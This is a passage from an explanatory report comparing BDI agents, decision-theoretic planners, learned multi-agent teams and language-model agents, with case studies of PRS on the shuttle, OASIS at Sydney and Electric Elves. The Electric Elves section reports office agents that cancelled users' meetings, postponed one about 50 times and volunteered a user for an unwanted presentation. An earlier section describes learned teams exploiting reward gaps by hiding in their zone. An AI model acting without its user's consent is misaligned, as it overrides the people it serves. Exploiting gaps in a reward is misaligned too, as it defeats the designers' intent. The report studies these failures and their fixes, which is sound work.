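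Choosing plans by simulation needs less modelling than a Dec-POMDP. The programmer has to state the effects of each action so that the agent can simulate it, but can count achieved goals instead of writing a detailed reward function. The search is also limited to the plan library, so it can't produce a plan that nobody wrote. It takes time during execution, which commitment was meant to save. *Intention Progression using Quantitative Summary Information* (2021) reduces this time by analysing the goal-plan trees before execution and using the results to guide the search, which then needs significantly fewer simulations.

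It's hard to judge how much the approach improves performance on realistic tasks. In *Progressing Intention Progression*, Logan, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith complained that research on goal-plan trees was fragmented and called for a shared contest. The survey *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) finds that researchers increasingly use learning to represent intentions and make plans, but that the choice of which desires to commit to has been little explored.

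The most relevant extension for teams is *Intention-Aware Multiagent Scheduling* (Dann, Thangarajah and colleagues, 2020), in which agents consider other agents' intentions when they simulate the future. They produced better schedules than leading schedulers that ignore other agents, whether those agents were cooperative, selfish or hostile. In Tileworld, an agent that simulates its partner's next steps could avoid chasing the same hole without sending a message.

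To do so, the agent needs some idea of what its partner intends. Teammates that share a plan library already know which plans the others could be following, but they may be wrong about which one a partner has chosen, particularly if the partner has seen something they haven't. The agent can then send a message to ask, or divide its simulations among several possible plans. With eight helicopters and three possible plans each, a pilot would face 3⁷, or 2,187, combinations of plans for the other seven, and a search that must finish within a second could try each only a few times.

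## Training experiments: learned team policies and learned plans

Every comparison so far has relied on a model with its probabilities or a library of plans that people wrote by hand. Learning can replace much of this work, though people still have to build the simulator and write the reward. A team can learn a joint policy by trial and error in a simulator, and a BDI agent can learn which of its plans work or get new ones from a language model.

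No recent experiment seems to run a learned team and a BDI team on the same task. The nearest substitute for the BDI team is a scripted controller, a hand-written program that picks actions by fixed rules. Like a plan library, it contains only what its author thought of, but it has no interpreter that commits to plans or keeps teammates informed.

### How a team learns

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) treats a task as a Dec-POMDP without writing out the probabilities. It only needs a simulator that produces the next state and observations when the agents act. In the most common arrangement, centralised training with decentralised execution, the agents share information while they learn, and then each acts on its own observations. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) traces the idea to Dec-POMDP planning. One common method would handle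 the cargo mission roughly as follows.

1. Each helicopter gets a neural network that takes in its observations and returns a probability for each action. A recurrent network also carries a fixed set of numbers from step to step as a summary of the past.
2. The helicopters fly thousands of simulated missions, picking actions at random with these probabilities.
3. Another network, the critic, estimates how much reward the team can still expect. The helicopters don't need it in flight, so it may see the full state, including crashes that no transport noticed.
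4. The algorithm makes an action more likely if things went better than the critic expected, and less likely if they went worse.
5. After many rounds, the designer discards the critic and loads the policy networks into the helicopters.

The fourth step uses the difference between what happened and what the critic expected:

$$A_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

Here *r*ₜ is the reward in this step, *V* is the critic's estimate and γ is the discount factor. Suppose the critic's estimate is that the team will deliver 3.0 units of cargo. One transport becomes a scout, no reward arrives yet, and the estimate rises to 3.4. With γ = 1 the difference is +0.4, so the algorithm makes every helicopter's last action slightly more likely, although five of the six did not contribute to the improvement. These unwarranted adjustments cancel out over many missions, which is one reason training needs so much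 data.

Other methods learn a value for each action instead of a probability. In the simplest, value decomposition networks (VDN), the value of a joint action is the sum of the agents' own values:

$$Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})=\sum_i Q_i(h_i,a_i)$$

Training adjusts the sum to fit the joint reward. If each agent then chooses the action with its own highest value, the joint action has the highest sum. But a sum can't express every way in which agents depend on one another. In the earlier game, the team gets 2 if both agents choose *a* and 6 if both choose *b*, and loses 10 if they differ. To fit these rewards, the sums for the two matching pairs would have to total 8, and those for the two mismatched pairs −20. Both totals add up the same four individual action values, so they must be equal, and no set of values fits.

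None of these methods guarantees the best joint policy. Training usually ends at a policy that small changes no longer improve, and in this game it can end with both agents choosing *a*. In *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs*, Peralez, Delage and colleagues (2024) guarantee near-optimal reward by planning for one agent at a time, but they acknowledge that scaling such methods remains a major problem.

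Training replaces the optimiser's search with a very large number of simulated steps. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) allows 5 million steps for games such as cooperative Pong and 100 million for two layouts of Overcooked, a game in which two agents cook together in a small kitchen. A simulator running one step per second would need more than three years for 100 million steps. Recent simulators shorten training by running many copies of the game at once on a graphics processor (GPU). In *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025), four agents in a survival game trained for 250 million steps in 57 minutes on one GPU.

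Agents that learn an explicit model may need much less data. In *Distributed Intelligence in the Computing Continuum with Active Inference* (2025), three agents manage a distributed computing service. Agents that had learned a probabilistic model of their surroundings from fewer than 200 steps met their targets clearly more often than MARL agents that had trained for 400,000 steps. The paper states that it does not aim for a direct comparison.

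### Learned teams against scripted ones

*MARL-BattleGrounds* (Hawili, Altmann and Ramamoorthy, 2026) compares learned and scripted teams that receive the same information. Two teams of five fight on a map with obstacles, and each agent has a different role. The healer can't attack, for example, and the warrior reduces the damage that nearby teammates take. Agents see what is within their range and line of sight, and also receive information about their teammates. A team normally wins by reaching 20 points, and a game lasts at most 300 steps.

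The researchers trained teams with six learning methods on 42 maps, mostly against current or earlier copies of themselves. In 5% of the games, the opponents were scripted controllers, and one of the three controllers never appeared in training. The final games used five maps that no team had trained on.

After 40 million steps, every learned team still lost to the scripted controllers, by 1.7 to 12.5 points per game. The learned teams began to win half their games after 51 to 166 million steps. After 250 million steps, all six learned teams ranked above all three controllers, and the best one won 579 of 600 games against them. The faster methods took about four hours on one GPU to train for 250 million steps.

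The winning method, recurrent IPPO, gives each agent a critic that uses only that agent's observations, so sharing information in training is not always an advantage. However, all five agents shared one network, which each ran separately.

The four hours do not include designing the reward or searching for good settings. The search took 84 trials of 40 million steps, which would take 56 hours at the speed of the faster methods. Because a win or loss at the end of a game gives little information about any one action, the agents also received small rewards for kills, damage, useful healing and staying near the healer. Without a penalty for standing in their own zone, teams learned to hide there, and most healing went to teammates at full health. The researchers found and corrected these problems by watching what went wrong, much as BDI developers correct a plan library.

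The scripted controllers were not revised in response to the learned teams, so the scores show how much training it takes to beat these particular programs. Another month of programming on the controllers might have changed that amount.

The learned teams also had plenty of room to improve. The game's lead developer, controlling all five agents by hand, beat the best one 21–4, 20–8 and 21–1. Each agent has one powerful ability that it can use only occasionally. About 60% of uses would fall within four steps of a teammate's by chance, and 89% of the developer's did. The learned team's figure was 57%, so it showed no sign of timing the abilities together. The comparison favours the human, who decided for all five agents together and had unlimited time to think. But a BDI team plan can easily express a joint attack, using a shared start condition and a message sent when that condition holds.

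### New positions, new partners and new team sizes

Hawili and colleagues also set up eight endgame positions, each nearly lost but with a verified way to win within 5 to 10 steps. In one, the healer has one health point left and must use its turns to heal a teammate who acts as bait. The nine learned and scripted teams won 23 of 18,432 games, no better than random play. In most positions the opponents needed one more kill to win and got it within two steps.

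Replacing one agent in the winning team with an agent that another method had trained for the same role also hurt performance. The team did worse in 24 of 25 cases, by 0.8 to 7.2 points per game, and with four of the replacements it lost more games than it won. A replacement did more harm the farther it stood from its teammates, because healing and protection work only at close range. The other four agents didn't adjust. On a map 20 units long, their average distances from one another changed by at most 0.12 units.

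A BDI team can have the same problem, since STEAM assumes that all teammates follow its rules. But the developer has written those rules down, so someone else can read them and build a compatible agent, whereas a learned team's conventions exist only in its network weights. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) tests for this problem directly by training agents only with learned partners and then pairing them with four families of hand-written ones.

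Many networks are also built for a fixed team size. Each agent in MARL-BattleGrounds chooses among eleven targets: nobody, itself, four teammates and five enemies. A sixth team member would have no place in the network, so the designer would have to change the network and train it further. A plan with the trigger `crashed(S)` applies to any number of scouts, although it may be a poor plan for a larger team. The tournament fixes the team size at five, so it can't test how well a policy would play a whole game with one member more or fewer.

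### Language models that choose every action

A large language model can control an agent without training on the task, by receiving a text description of the situation and replying with an action. Hawili and colleagues tried this with Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, which controlled each of the five agents separately. Almost all of its replies (99.97%) were legal moves, but it won none of its 90 games, drawing 13 and losing 77. Its agents rarely attacked and stayed far apart. The researchers had turned off the model's step-by-step reasoning and given it no memory of earlier turns, and they caution that larger models might do better.

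*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger models a better chance. In its survival game, ALEM, three agents explore, gather materials, build and fight. Some jobs need two or three agents to act on the same target in the same step, and others need one agent to start and another to finish within a time limit. At the easy level, the longest time limits range from 9 to 17 steps, and an agent doing another role's job succeeds 70% of the time. At the hard level, these figures fall to 3 to 6 steps and 10%.

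Each language model received the rules, its recent observations, its teammates' messages and a private notepad. The researchers compared 13 models with learned teams, people and a hand-written policy. The table gives each team's score as a percentage of the maximum reward.

| Team | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hand-written policy that sees the full state | 31.1 | 28.3 | 11.4 |
| Best learned team, 1 billion steps | 21.4 | 19.9 | 15.3 |
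| Best learned team, 100 million steps | 15.1 | 14.2 | 9.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.1 | 18.6 | 15.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.1 | 7.4 | 8.6 |
| Average of 13 language models | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.2 |
| Three people, one session per level | 26.6 | not played | 22.1 |

The hand-written policy beat the learned teams at the easy and medium levels, but the comparison is unequal because the policy has access to the whole map, chooses actions for all three agents at once and can simulate the next step exactly. A BDI team with only its own observations would have none of these advantages. At the hard level, the best learned team with a billion steps of training beat the hand-written policy, probably because that policy uses the same order of priorities at every level, whereas the learned teams trained separately at each level.

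The learned agents mostly received individual rewards in training, and only those that took part in a joint job received its bonus. They were therefore not directly optimising the team score in the table.

At the hard level, Gemini scored the same as a team trained for a billion steps, which suggests that general knowledge can substitute for a lot of training. GPT-5.4 was good at ordinary tasks but weak at joint ones. At the hard level it earned 11.8% of the reward for ordinary tasks and 4.2% of that for coordination, compared with 13.8% and 17.5% for Gemini. Both models date from early 2026, and newer models may well score higher.

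Much of Gemini's coordination depended on messages. Without them, its coordination score at the hard level fell from 17.5% to 5.3%, while its score on ordinary tasks fell only from 13.8% to 11.6%. Removing the notepad instead lowered the coordination score to 13.1%. Gemini used the notepad much as a BDI agent uses its intentions, and 69% of its entries contained an ordered list of future steps. Gemma-4-31B, a smaller model, wrote such a list in 33% of its entries and coordinated about as well without the notepad as with it.

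Language models also coordinated worse with unfamiliar partners. All six teams that combined different models had lower coordination scores than the average of those models' scores in single-model teams. The mean difference was 3.3 percentage points. Six teams are too few to determine which combinations are worst.

### What each decision costs

In MARL-BattleGrounds, the small language model took a median of 1.7 seconds to reply. In Karaduman and colleagues' tests, the Jason interpreter took about 6.5 milliseconds per decision with flat plans on a PC, and 150 milliseconds with long chains of subgoals. One model call takes about as long as 260 flat decisions or 11 nested ones. The game waits for slow players, so this delay didn't affect the language model's score. In an environment that didn't wait, the model would also miss anything that happened during those 1.7 seconds. The delay would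 hardly matter for helicopters that choose a path every few minutes.

Hawili and colleagues don't report how long a learned policy takes to make one decision, but their training speed gives an upper bound. One method trained at 29,878 game steps per second with 1,024 games running at once, so one step of all the games took about 34 milliseconds, including the simulation, the learning and the decisions of 10,240 agents. Training ran on a powerful GPU that handles many agents together, so this doesn't show how fast one network would run on a helicopter's own computer.

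Learned policies need less computing in total if the team has many missions to fly. Tessera and colleagues trained a team for a billion steps in under two days on one GPU. Their open-weight language models took 10 to 30 hours on three GPUs to play 20 games at one level. If each run used all three, that is 30 to 90 GPU-hours, about as much as the whole training run. The best of these models scored 8.0 at the hard level, against the learned team's 15.3. A language model is the better choice for a team that plays only one game in a world for which nobody has a fast simulator.

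### Learning inside a BDI agent

A BDI system can learn one part of its cycle and leave the rest to ordinary code. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, the October 2025 survey by Agiollo and Omicini, sorts 98 papers by which part is learned. Learning is applied to planning in 62 papers and to representing beliefs in 46, with some overlap. Another 7 apply it to belief revision, which resolves conflicts between old and new information, and 3 to choosing which goals to commit to. None uses it to generate the agent's options. The survey attributes this to the unreliability of learned models, and ordinary matching already generates options quickly and without errors.

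These figures overstate the interest in BDI itself. The survey includes any agent whose parts can be mapped onto beliefs, desires or intentions, and 50 of the 98 papers use language models, often without mentioning BDI.

The most direct use of learning is to choose among plans that people have already written. In work from 2010 and 2011 that the survey describes, Singh and colleagues let the agent estimate from experience how likely each plan is to succeed, using a decision tree, which sorts situations by a series of questions about them. Wan and colleagues (2018) instead learn how much reward each plan brings. Either method gives the interpreter a reason to prefer one applicable plan to another, which the basic PRS loop lacks.

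As a rough estimate, if one scouting plan succeeds 60% of the time and another 70%, an agent needs about 350 attempts with each to tell reliably which is better. If the better plan could differ between 64 situations, learning each one separately would take 44,800 missions. At 20 steps per mission, that is fewer than a million simulated steps, compared with 250 million in MARL-BattleGrounds. The tasks are different, but the gap is mainly because the BDI agent chooses between two plans once per mission, whereas a fighter in the game chooses one of 198 combinations of move, target and ability at every step. A decision tree would need still fewer missions, because it groups situations whose differences don't affect the outcome.

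However, the agent can't learn anything outside its library, and it may blame the wrong plan. If a good scouting plan fails because the agent chose a bad subplan, the failure counts against both plans. The agent may then avoid the scouting plan and never find out that a different subplan would have worked.

The survey describes how these systems learn, but not how much reward the learning added. It finds that only 25 of the 98 systems update what they have learned while the agent is running. The rest, like the learned teams in MARL-BattleGrounds and ALEM, keep the model they started with, so they can't adapt if the task changes.

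Language models could take over writing the plan library. Of the 62 papers on planning, 51 deal with generating plans, mostly with language models. Voyager, for example, stores the skills it learns as text and reuses them like a plan library. But most of these models write instructions in ordinary language, and only a few papers produce plans in a formal notation that a BDI interpreter could run. No study seems to measure both how well a team performs and how much computation it uses when its interpreters run plans from a language model.

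In MARL-BattleGrounds, each game took about 700 calls to the language model. Generating a library of 100 plans, with one call for each, would take 100 calls, and the interpreter could then use the library in every game without calling the model again. Somebody would still have to check the plans, because an error in one condition can make an agent ignore an emergency or repeat a step endlessly.

### Behaviour outside the simulator

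All the teams in MARL-BattleGrounds and ALEM trained and played in the same program. New maps test whether a policy has memorised the layout, but the rules of movement, sight and damage stay the same. In MARL-BattleGrounds these rules are deterministic, so the only randomness comes from the policies and the choice of starting conditions. In the real world, a radio may fail or a helicopter may respond late to its controls.

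A learned policy is vulnerable to such differences for the same reason as Nair and Tambe's optimiser, which sent too few scouts when the crash rate in its model was too low. Nair and Tambe could discover this by changing one number and running the optimiser again. With a learned policy, the designer has to change the simulator and retrain the team, which took about four hours for the faster methods in MARL-BattleGrounds and up to two days in ALEM. Designers often vary the simulator's settings during training so that the policy can't depend on any one of them, but this protects only against differences in the settings they thought to vary.

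Some researchers now test learned teams on physical robots. *JaxRobotarium* (2025) connects fast simulated training to the Robotarium, a laboratory where researchers can run their programs on small wheeled robots. Such tests can reveal errors in how the simulator models motion and sensing. They can't show how a team would respond to mission events missing from the simulator, because few such events occur in a laboratory.

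## Case reports: applied systems and the work of building them

Laboratory tests of a learned team mostly produce events that its designers anticipated. Systems built for particular users run into unexpected events, and reports on these systems also describe some of the work of building them. However, many of these systems ran only in simulation.

### A stuck sensor on the space shuttle

PRS's best-documented application is the shuttle's reaction control system, a set of small jets that turn the spacecraft. In each of its three modules, regulators reduce the pressure of stored helium from about 3,000 psi to about 245 psi, and the helium then pushes fuel and oxidiser out of their tanks. Georgeff and Ingrand set out to automate the procedures in the malfunction manuals that astronauts followed when something failed.

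The system runs two copies of PRS that exchange messages. One, called RCS, holds most of the malfunction procedures, much as they appear in the manuals, and works only with pressures and valve positions. The other, INTERFACE, reads the sensors, checks them for faults and asks an astronaut to move the switches that control the valves. This division keeps the procedures short, because they don't have to include the cross-checks that every reading needs.

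Suppose one of the two pressure sensors on an oxidiser tank jams at 170 psi while the true pressure is 245.

1. The low reading sets off an alarm. RCS adopts its plan for pressure alarms and asks INTERFACE for the tank's pressure.
2. INTERFACE has meanwhile detected that the two sensors disagree. It waits a few seconds in case the difference is temporary, then checks whether either reading is outside the normal limits. It finds that 170 is, and treats that sensor as faulty.
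3. INTERFACE ignores the faulty sensor and reports 245 psi. It answers the request only now because of the priority rule for safety checks described earlier.
4. RCS concludes that the alarm was false.
5. The faulty sensor also triggers another plan in INTERFACE. The shuttle's computers used that sensor to detect excess pressure, so under a flight rule the tank has lost its protection against it.

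INTERFACE reaches the last conclusion because the flight rule is a separate plan, which applies whenever that sensor fails. No procedure for low-pressure alarms would have led to that conclusion.

The test for a faulty sensor is the one astronauts and mission controllers used, and it can go wrong. If a sensor sticks at the normal 245 psi and the tank later leaks until the true pressure is 170, the test identifies the working sensor as faulty, and RCS dismisses a genuine alarm. This requires two faults, so it should be much rarer than a single sensor fault, but a sensor stuck at a normal value goes unnoticed until the pressure changes. The plan therefore relies on a judgement about probabilities but contains no explicit probability to check or update.

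In another scenario a regulator fails and the pressure rises above 300 psi. RCS shuts off the failed regulator and opens the valve to the spare. It then waits for the pressure to fall below 300 psi before returning control of the valve to the onboard computers, which would otherwise shut it again. The manual already specified this wait. An optimiser could have discovered it only if its model had included the computers' behaviour.

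All these runs used a simulator that the project built, which could imitate misread sensors, stuck valves, leaks and failed regulators. Georgeff and Ingrand call the experiments a "severe and positive test", but also state that critical research problems remained before anyone could rely on the system in space. They planned further tests on the main shuttle simulators at the Johnson Space Center. The runs show that the plans work together as intended, but because the same project supplied both the plans and the faults, they give little evidence of how the system would handle unforeseen faults.

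### Landing order at Sydney

A PRS application for air traffic got closer to real use. At Sydney airport, a controller called the Flow Director decides the order in which aircraft land and asks pilots to change speed, take a longer or shorter path, or circle. The airport could land 60 aircraft an hour on two intersecting runways in good weather, but the rate could fall to 12 with other combinations of runways. *The OASIS Air Traffic Management System* (Ljungberg and Lucas, 1992) describes a program that advises the Flow Director, with one agent for each arriving aircraft and five shared agents, including one that chooses the landing order.

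Suppose three aircraft could land at 01:01, 01:02 and 01:03, on a runway that needs three minutes between landings. Keeping the first at 01:01 would put the others at 01:04 and 01:07, a total delay of six minutes. OASIS instead has the first speed up and land at 01:00, which puts the others at 01:03 and 01:06 and reduces the total delay to four minutes. Each aircraft's agent then works out how to meet its time. The second aircraft can descend at 280 knots instead of 300 or fly 7.5 extra nautical miles, and the Flow Director picks one. If it descends at 280 knots and passes a radio beacon a minute late, its agent returns it to 300 knots so that it still lands at 01:03. The agent requests a new time, which would also delay the third aircraft, only if no change of speed or path would be enough.

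OASIS therefore contains an optimiser. Ten aircraft can land in 3,628,800 different orders, and the sequencing agent searches for the order with the lowest cost, such as total delay weighted by each aircraft's priority. If the answer is needed before the search ends, the agent returns the best order found so far and adds any remaining aircraft at the end, first come, first served. It uses one predicted time per aircraft, without probabilities. The aircraft agents deal with uncertainty by monitoring progress and correcting it.

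*BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) explains how the sequencing agent applies Bratman's idea of commitment. The agent keeps a schedule until all the aircraft have landed or it believes that the next one can't meet its scheduled time. Under classical decision theory, it would recalculate the whole order after any change in the wind, even if every aircraft could still land on time. Rao and Georgeff don't measure how much this commitment increases or reduces delays at Sydney.

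In 1992 OASIS had been in development for two and a half years and ran only on simulated traffic. The simulations used realistic peak loads of 65 arrivals in three and a half hours. By 1995 it ran 70 to 80 agents at once and was in parallel evaluation trials at Sydney, using live radar data. NYU Stern's *OASIS (Optimal Aircraft Sequencing using Intelligent Scheduling)* describes it as a prototype that advises controllers, so a controller could have caught its mistakes before they affected an aircraft. These accounts don't report how much it reduced delays.

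Conventional programs already did part of this work. Ljungberg and Lucas mention COMPAS, written in FORTRAN and C, which Frankfurt airport had used since 1989, and MAESTRO, written in Ada and used at Paris's Orly airport. Both could handle only one runway, and COMPAS did not monitor whether aircraft kept to the sequence. OASIS was meant to do more, but a landing sequencer clearly did not need a BDI architecture to be useful.

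Reports on telecommunications give less detail. *An architecture for real-time reasoning and system control* (Ingrand, Georgeff and Rao, 1992) presents a PRS application that diagnoses and controls failures and overloads in a telecommunications network. Rao and Georgeff list it among the large-scale applications of PRS and its successor dMARS, but don't say whether it controlled a live network. The same list includes an air-combat simulation, where the simulator itself was the product and the plans described how pilots reason.

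### Electric Elves: when to ask a person

Electric Elves, a system of office assistants that ran at the University of Southern California around 2001, gave decision theory a long trial with real users. Each member of a research group had an agent called Friday, which rescheduled meetings, volunteered its user to give presentations, ordered lunch and tracked the user's location. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) report in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* that the group used the system for over six months. Tambe and colleagues report nine months of continuous running and 15 to 20 agents.

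Friday often had to choose whether to make a decision itself or ask its user. If a user was late for a meeting, the user knew best whether to cancel it, but might not answer while everyone else waited. The first version learned this choice from examples. For each situation, Friday recorded about a dozen facts, the action its user preferred, and whether the user wanted it to make such decisions alone in future. It used these records to build two decision trees, one for what to do and one for when to ask.

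Early tests went well, but when the second tree told Friday to ask, it waited indefinitely for an answer. The developers added a limit of five minutes, after which Friday acted alone. Once the system was running day and night, it made several serious mistakes:

- One Friday cancelled its user's meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its examples.
- Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit forced it to choose.
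- One postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time, which adds up to about four hours.
- One volunteered its user for a presentation that he did not want to give.

The learned rules ignored how bad a mistake would be and how much harm a series of small delays would do. Scerri and colleagues thought Friday might eventually have learned good rules, but only from a very large amount of data. They replaced the decision trees with an MDP that chooses among whole sequences of actions, such as asking, postponing the meeting, asking again and finally deciding alone.

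To compare such sequences, they calculate expected utility. Suppose Friday asks its user and takes the decision back at time *T* if there is no answer. If *P*(*t*) is the probability density of an answer at time *t*, *Q*_H and *Q*_A are the expected quality of the user's and the agent's decisions, and *W*(*t*) is the cost to the team of having waited until *t*, the expected utility is

$$EU=\int_0^T P(t)\,\bigl[Q_H(t)-W(t)\bigr]\,dt+\bigl[Q_A(T)-W(T)\bigr]\int_T^\infty P(t)\,dt.$$

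The first term covers users who answer in time, and the second covers those who don't. In an invented example, the user's decision is worth 10 and Friday's own is worth 2, because Friday sometimes makes a serious mistake. The user answers within five minutes 60% of the time, at an average waiting cost of 1. The waiting cost is 2 if five minutes pass without an answer, and it rises to 20 if no answer ever comes. Postponing the meeting costs 1.5, prevents further waiting costs and gives the user time to answer in three quarters of the remaining cases.

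| What Friday does | Expected utility |
|---|---:|
| Decides alone at once | 2.0 |
| Asks and waits indefinitely | −2.6 |
| Asks, then decides alone after five minutes | 5.4 |
| Asks, postpones after five minutes, asks again, then decides alone | 7.2 |

The last figure is 0.6 × (10 − 1) + 0.4 × (0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 − 2 − 1.5). The ranking of the strategies depends on the numbers. For example, if postponing reduced the value by 7 instead of 1.5, the last strategy would be worth 5.0, and Friday should decide alone after five minutes.

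The MDP version made many thousands of decisions, and Scerri and colleagues report that these were consistently sensible. This is good evidence that a small decision model can run unattended among real people for months, but weaker evidence that the calculation was necessary. The list of mistakes doesn't show how often the old version failed, and a hand-written rule, "never cancel without asking, and postpone at most twice", would have prevented three of the four mistakes.

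According to Tambe and colleagues, the agents in Electric Elves carried out a BDI team plan, with BDI rules controlling communication among them, and used MDPs only for single tasks within it. This kept each MDP small enough to solve easily, but it means that Electric Elves also doesn't show that a team can run on an optimised joint policy. The MDP also assumed that Friday could observe everything relevant, so the group later developed methods for partially observable versions and tested their speed on problems taken from the office.

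Robot teams have used optimisation for the joint decision itself. In the mid-2000s, Rosemary Emery-Montemerlo and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University turned the method of solving a small game at each step, described earlier, into a real-time controller for robots. They grouped similar observation histories to keep the games small. This was a laboratory demonstration, far short of months of daily use.

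### Writing procedures and writing models

The shuttle project had an unusual advantage because experts had already written down how to handle a leak. The developers still had to add the sensor checks, the tasks that monitor each valve and the rules for ordering plans.

Plans can also be quick to change. Rao and Georgeff report that replacing FORTRAN rules with plans in the air-combat simulation cut the time needed to change the pilots' tactics from two months to less than a day. They attribute this partly to a notation that lets users express what they know without low-level programming. This comparison with FORTRAN doesn't show that plans are quicker to change than a decision model. Someone who already has a model can change one probability and run the optimiser again, which may take minutes for a small task.

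They also claim that developers can add plans one at a time without modifying existing ones. The text of the existing plans does stay the same, but a new plan can still change the agent's behaviour by interfering with an old one.

For each decision in Electric Elves, the modeller had to supply the expected quality of each possible decision-maker's choice, the probability that each would respond by a given time, the penalty for waiting, and the penalty and effect of postponing. The developers could estimate response times from records of what users did. But no record shows how bad it is to leave six people waiting in a meeting room compared with moving their meeting, so someone has to judge that.

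An error in that judgement can bring back the old mistakes. If the modeller left out the nuisance of postponing a meeting, the optimal policy could be to postpone it repeatedly, as the learned rule did. An optimiser is worse than a careless plan author in one respect, because it systematically searches for actions that the model does not penalise. The earlier experiments with wrong crash rates tested errors in probabilities. Errors in the reward are harder to test for, since there may be no correct value to compare them with.

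Rao and Georgeff show formally what plan authors leave out. They start from a decision tree, which has branches for the agent's choices and for chance events, probabilities on the chance branches and a payoff at each end. They split it into separate trees, one for each way the chance events could turn out. The probabilities of these trees become the agent's beliefs, the payoffs become its desires, and the best courses of action become its intentions. The agent still chooses as decision theory prescribes. They then reduce every probability and payoff to yes or no, for cases where nobody has good estimates.

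This last step spares the plan author most of the modeller's work, but it also loses the distinction between a path that is 60% likely to be safe and one that is 90% likely. In the toy cargo example, that distinction determined whether to send two scouts or one.

Some of the work saved by not building a model is needed for testing instead. Nair and Tambe note that comparing role allocations without a model may require recreating a large number of scenarios in the field or in simulation. At the earlier rough figure of 350 runs per option, testing all 84 ways of dividing six helicopters would take about 29,400 missions. Only a simulator can run that many, and someone has to build it, with its own probabilities for crashes and lost signals.

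### Reading and checking behaviour

Plans are easier to read than policies because they name the purpose of each step. A shuttle plan contains goals such as closing a valve, and an astronaut who knows the manual can follow it. AOS, a company that sells BDI software, claims that subject experts who aren't programmers can understand its agents' plans and trace an agent's beliefs, goals and intentions while it runs. Tambe and colleagues, who have worked with both approaches, write more cautiously that symbolic approaches such as BDI "arguably" help people understand the method.

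A small optimised policy can be just as readable. The Box Pushing policy described earlier can be stated in a few sentences. But a policy stored as a table with a billion entries, or as the weights of a neural network, can't be read this way. A reader can look up what the agent will do in one situation, but not why.

Anyone with the model can calculate the reason for a decision. In the Electric Elves example, Friday asks first because asking and then deciding alone is worth 5.4, while deciding at once is worth 2.0. A user who disagrees can point to the number that seems wrong. A plan that puts safety checks first also trades off a late answer against a wrong one, but its author never had to write down how much lateness would be too much. Stating the trade-off in numbers is an advantage of a reward model, as long as people understand the numbers well enough to dispute them.

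Even a policy's designers may not foresee how it responds to those numbers. Scerri and colleagues found that Friday could act more autonomously when the penalty for changing the team's arrangements was either very low or very high, and less autonomously in between. Raising this penalty slightly could therefore have the opposite effect from raising it a lot.

Users of Electric Elves sometimes wanted more direct control, for example to make sure that Friday would always ask them in certain circumstances. Scerri and colleagues added safety constraints, which let a user forbid or require an action, and the MDP optimises within those limits. A constraint that changes Friday's behaviour can only lower the expected reward in the model, but it still holds when the model is wrong, and a user can state it without knowing anything about utilities.

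Rao and Georgeff describe verifying some behaviours of BDI agents by model checking, in which a program examines every state that a formal description of a system can reach and tests whether a required property always holds. For example, it might check that an agent never keeps an intention it believes impossible. Unlike a set of test runs, a completed check covers every case in the description.

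The guarantee depends on that description, so developers must know how the environment can change, and the running program must match the formal agent. Rao and Georgeff's practical interpreter simplifies their theory considerably, storing only simple facts about the current state of the world.

Optimised policies may be hard to read, but developers can check them too. For a small team, the exact calculation that scores a joint policy can also give the probability of an event such as a transport flying over unscouted ground. As with model checking, the accuracy of the result depends on the accuracy of the environment model.

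Large plan libraries are hard to test because faults can occur together. If a system has plans for 40 different faults, a tester can try each one alone in 40 runs, but there are 9,880 sets of three faults, and the result may also depend on their order and the time between them. Reading the plans doesn't solve this. In the sensor example, the two plans that could conflict are each easy to understand, so reading them one at a time would probably not have revealed the problem.

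### Missing comparisons

None of these projects tested both approaches on the same task. Nobody tried an optimiser on the shuttle's faults, and the Sydney trials did not compare OASIS with a version that recalculated the landing order after every change. Electric Elves comes closest, with two versions in one office, but the change from decision trees to MDPs also introduced new ways of combining requests and delays, so the improvement can't be credited to expected utility alone.

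The choice of tasks also makes the labour hard to compare. PRS's developers applied it to shuttle faults, for which manuals existed, and Electric Elves used MDPs for small decisions that came up many times a day. Each approach may seem to need little labour because its developers chose tasks that suited it. The two and a half years for OASIS include work on the aircraft performance data, the sequencing search and the links between agents, and Ljungberg and Lucas don't separate out the time spent on plans.

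The people who built these systems also wrote most of the accounts. Rao and Georgeff conclude from their applications that the approach is particularly useful for complex distributed systems, and they list no projects that failed. Developers also publish failures, but often to introduce a remedy. Tambe describes nine failures of helicopter coordination before presenting STEAM, and reports on the Fridays describe four early mistakes before presenting the MDPs. Failures that nobody fixed are less likely to be published.

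*Beyond the elves* (Knoblock, Ambite and colleagues, 2008) is an exception. The Electric Elves project also produced the Travel Elves, which monitored trips, and deployed them at DARPA, which had funded the research. The deployment did not go exactly as planned, and the article describes what went wrong and the new research it led to. The project had been running successfully in its developers' offices, where the people who used the agents could also repair them.
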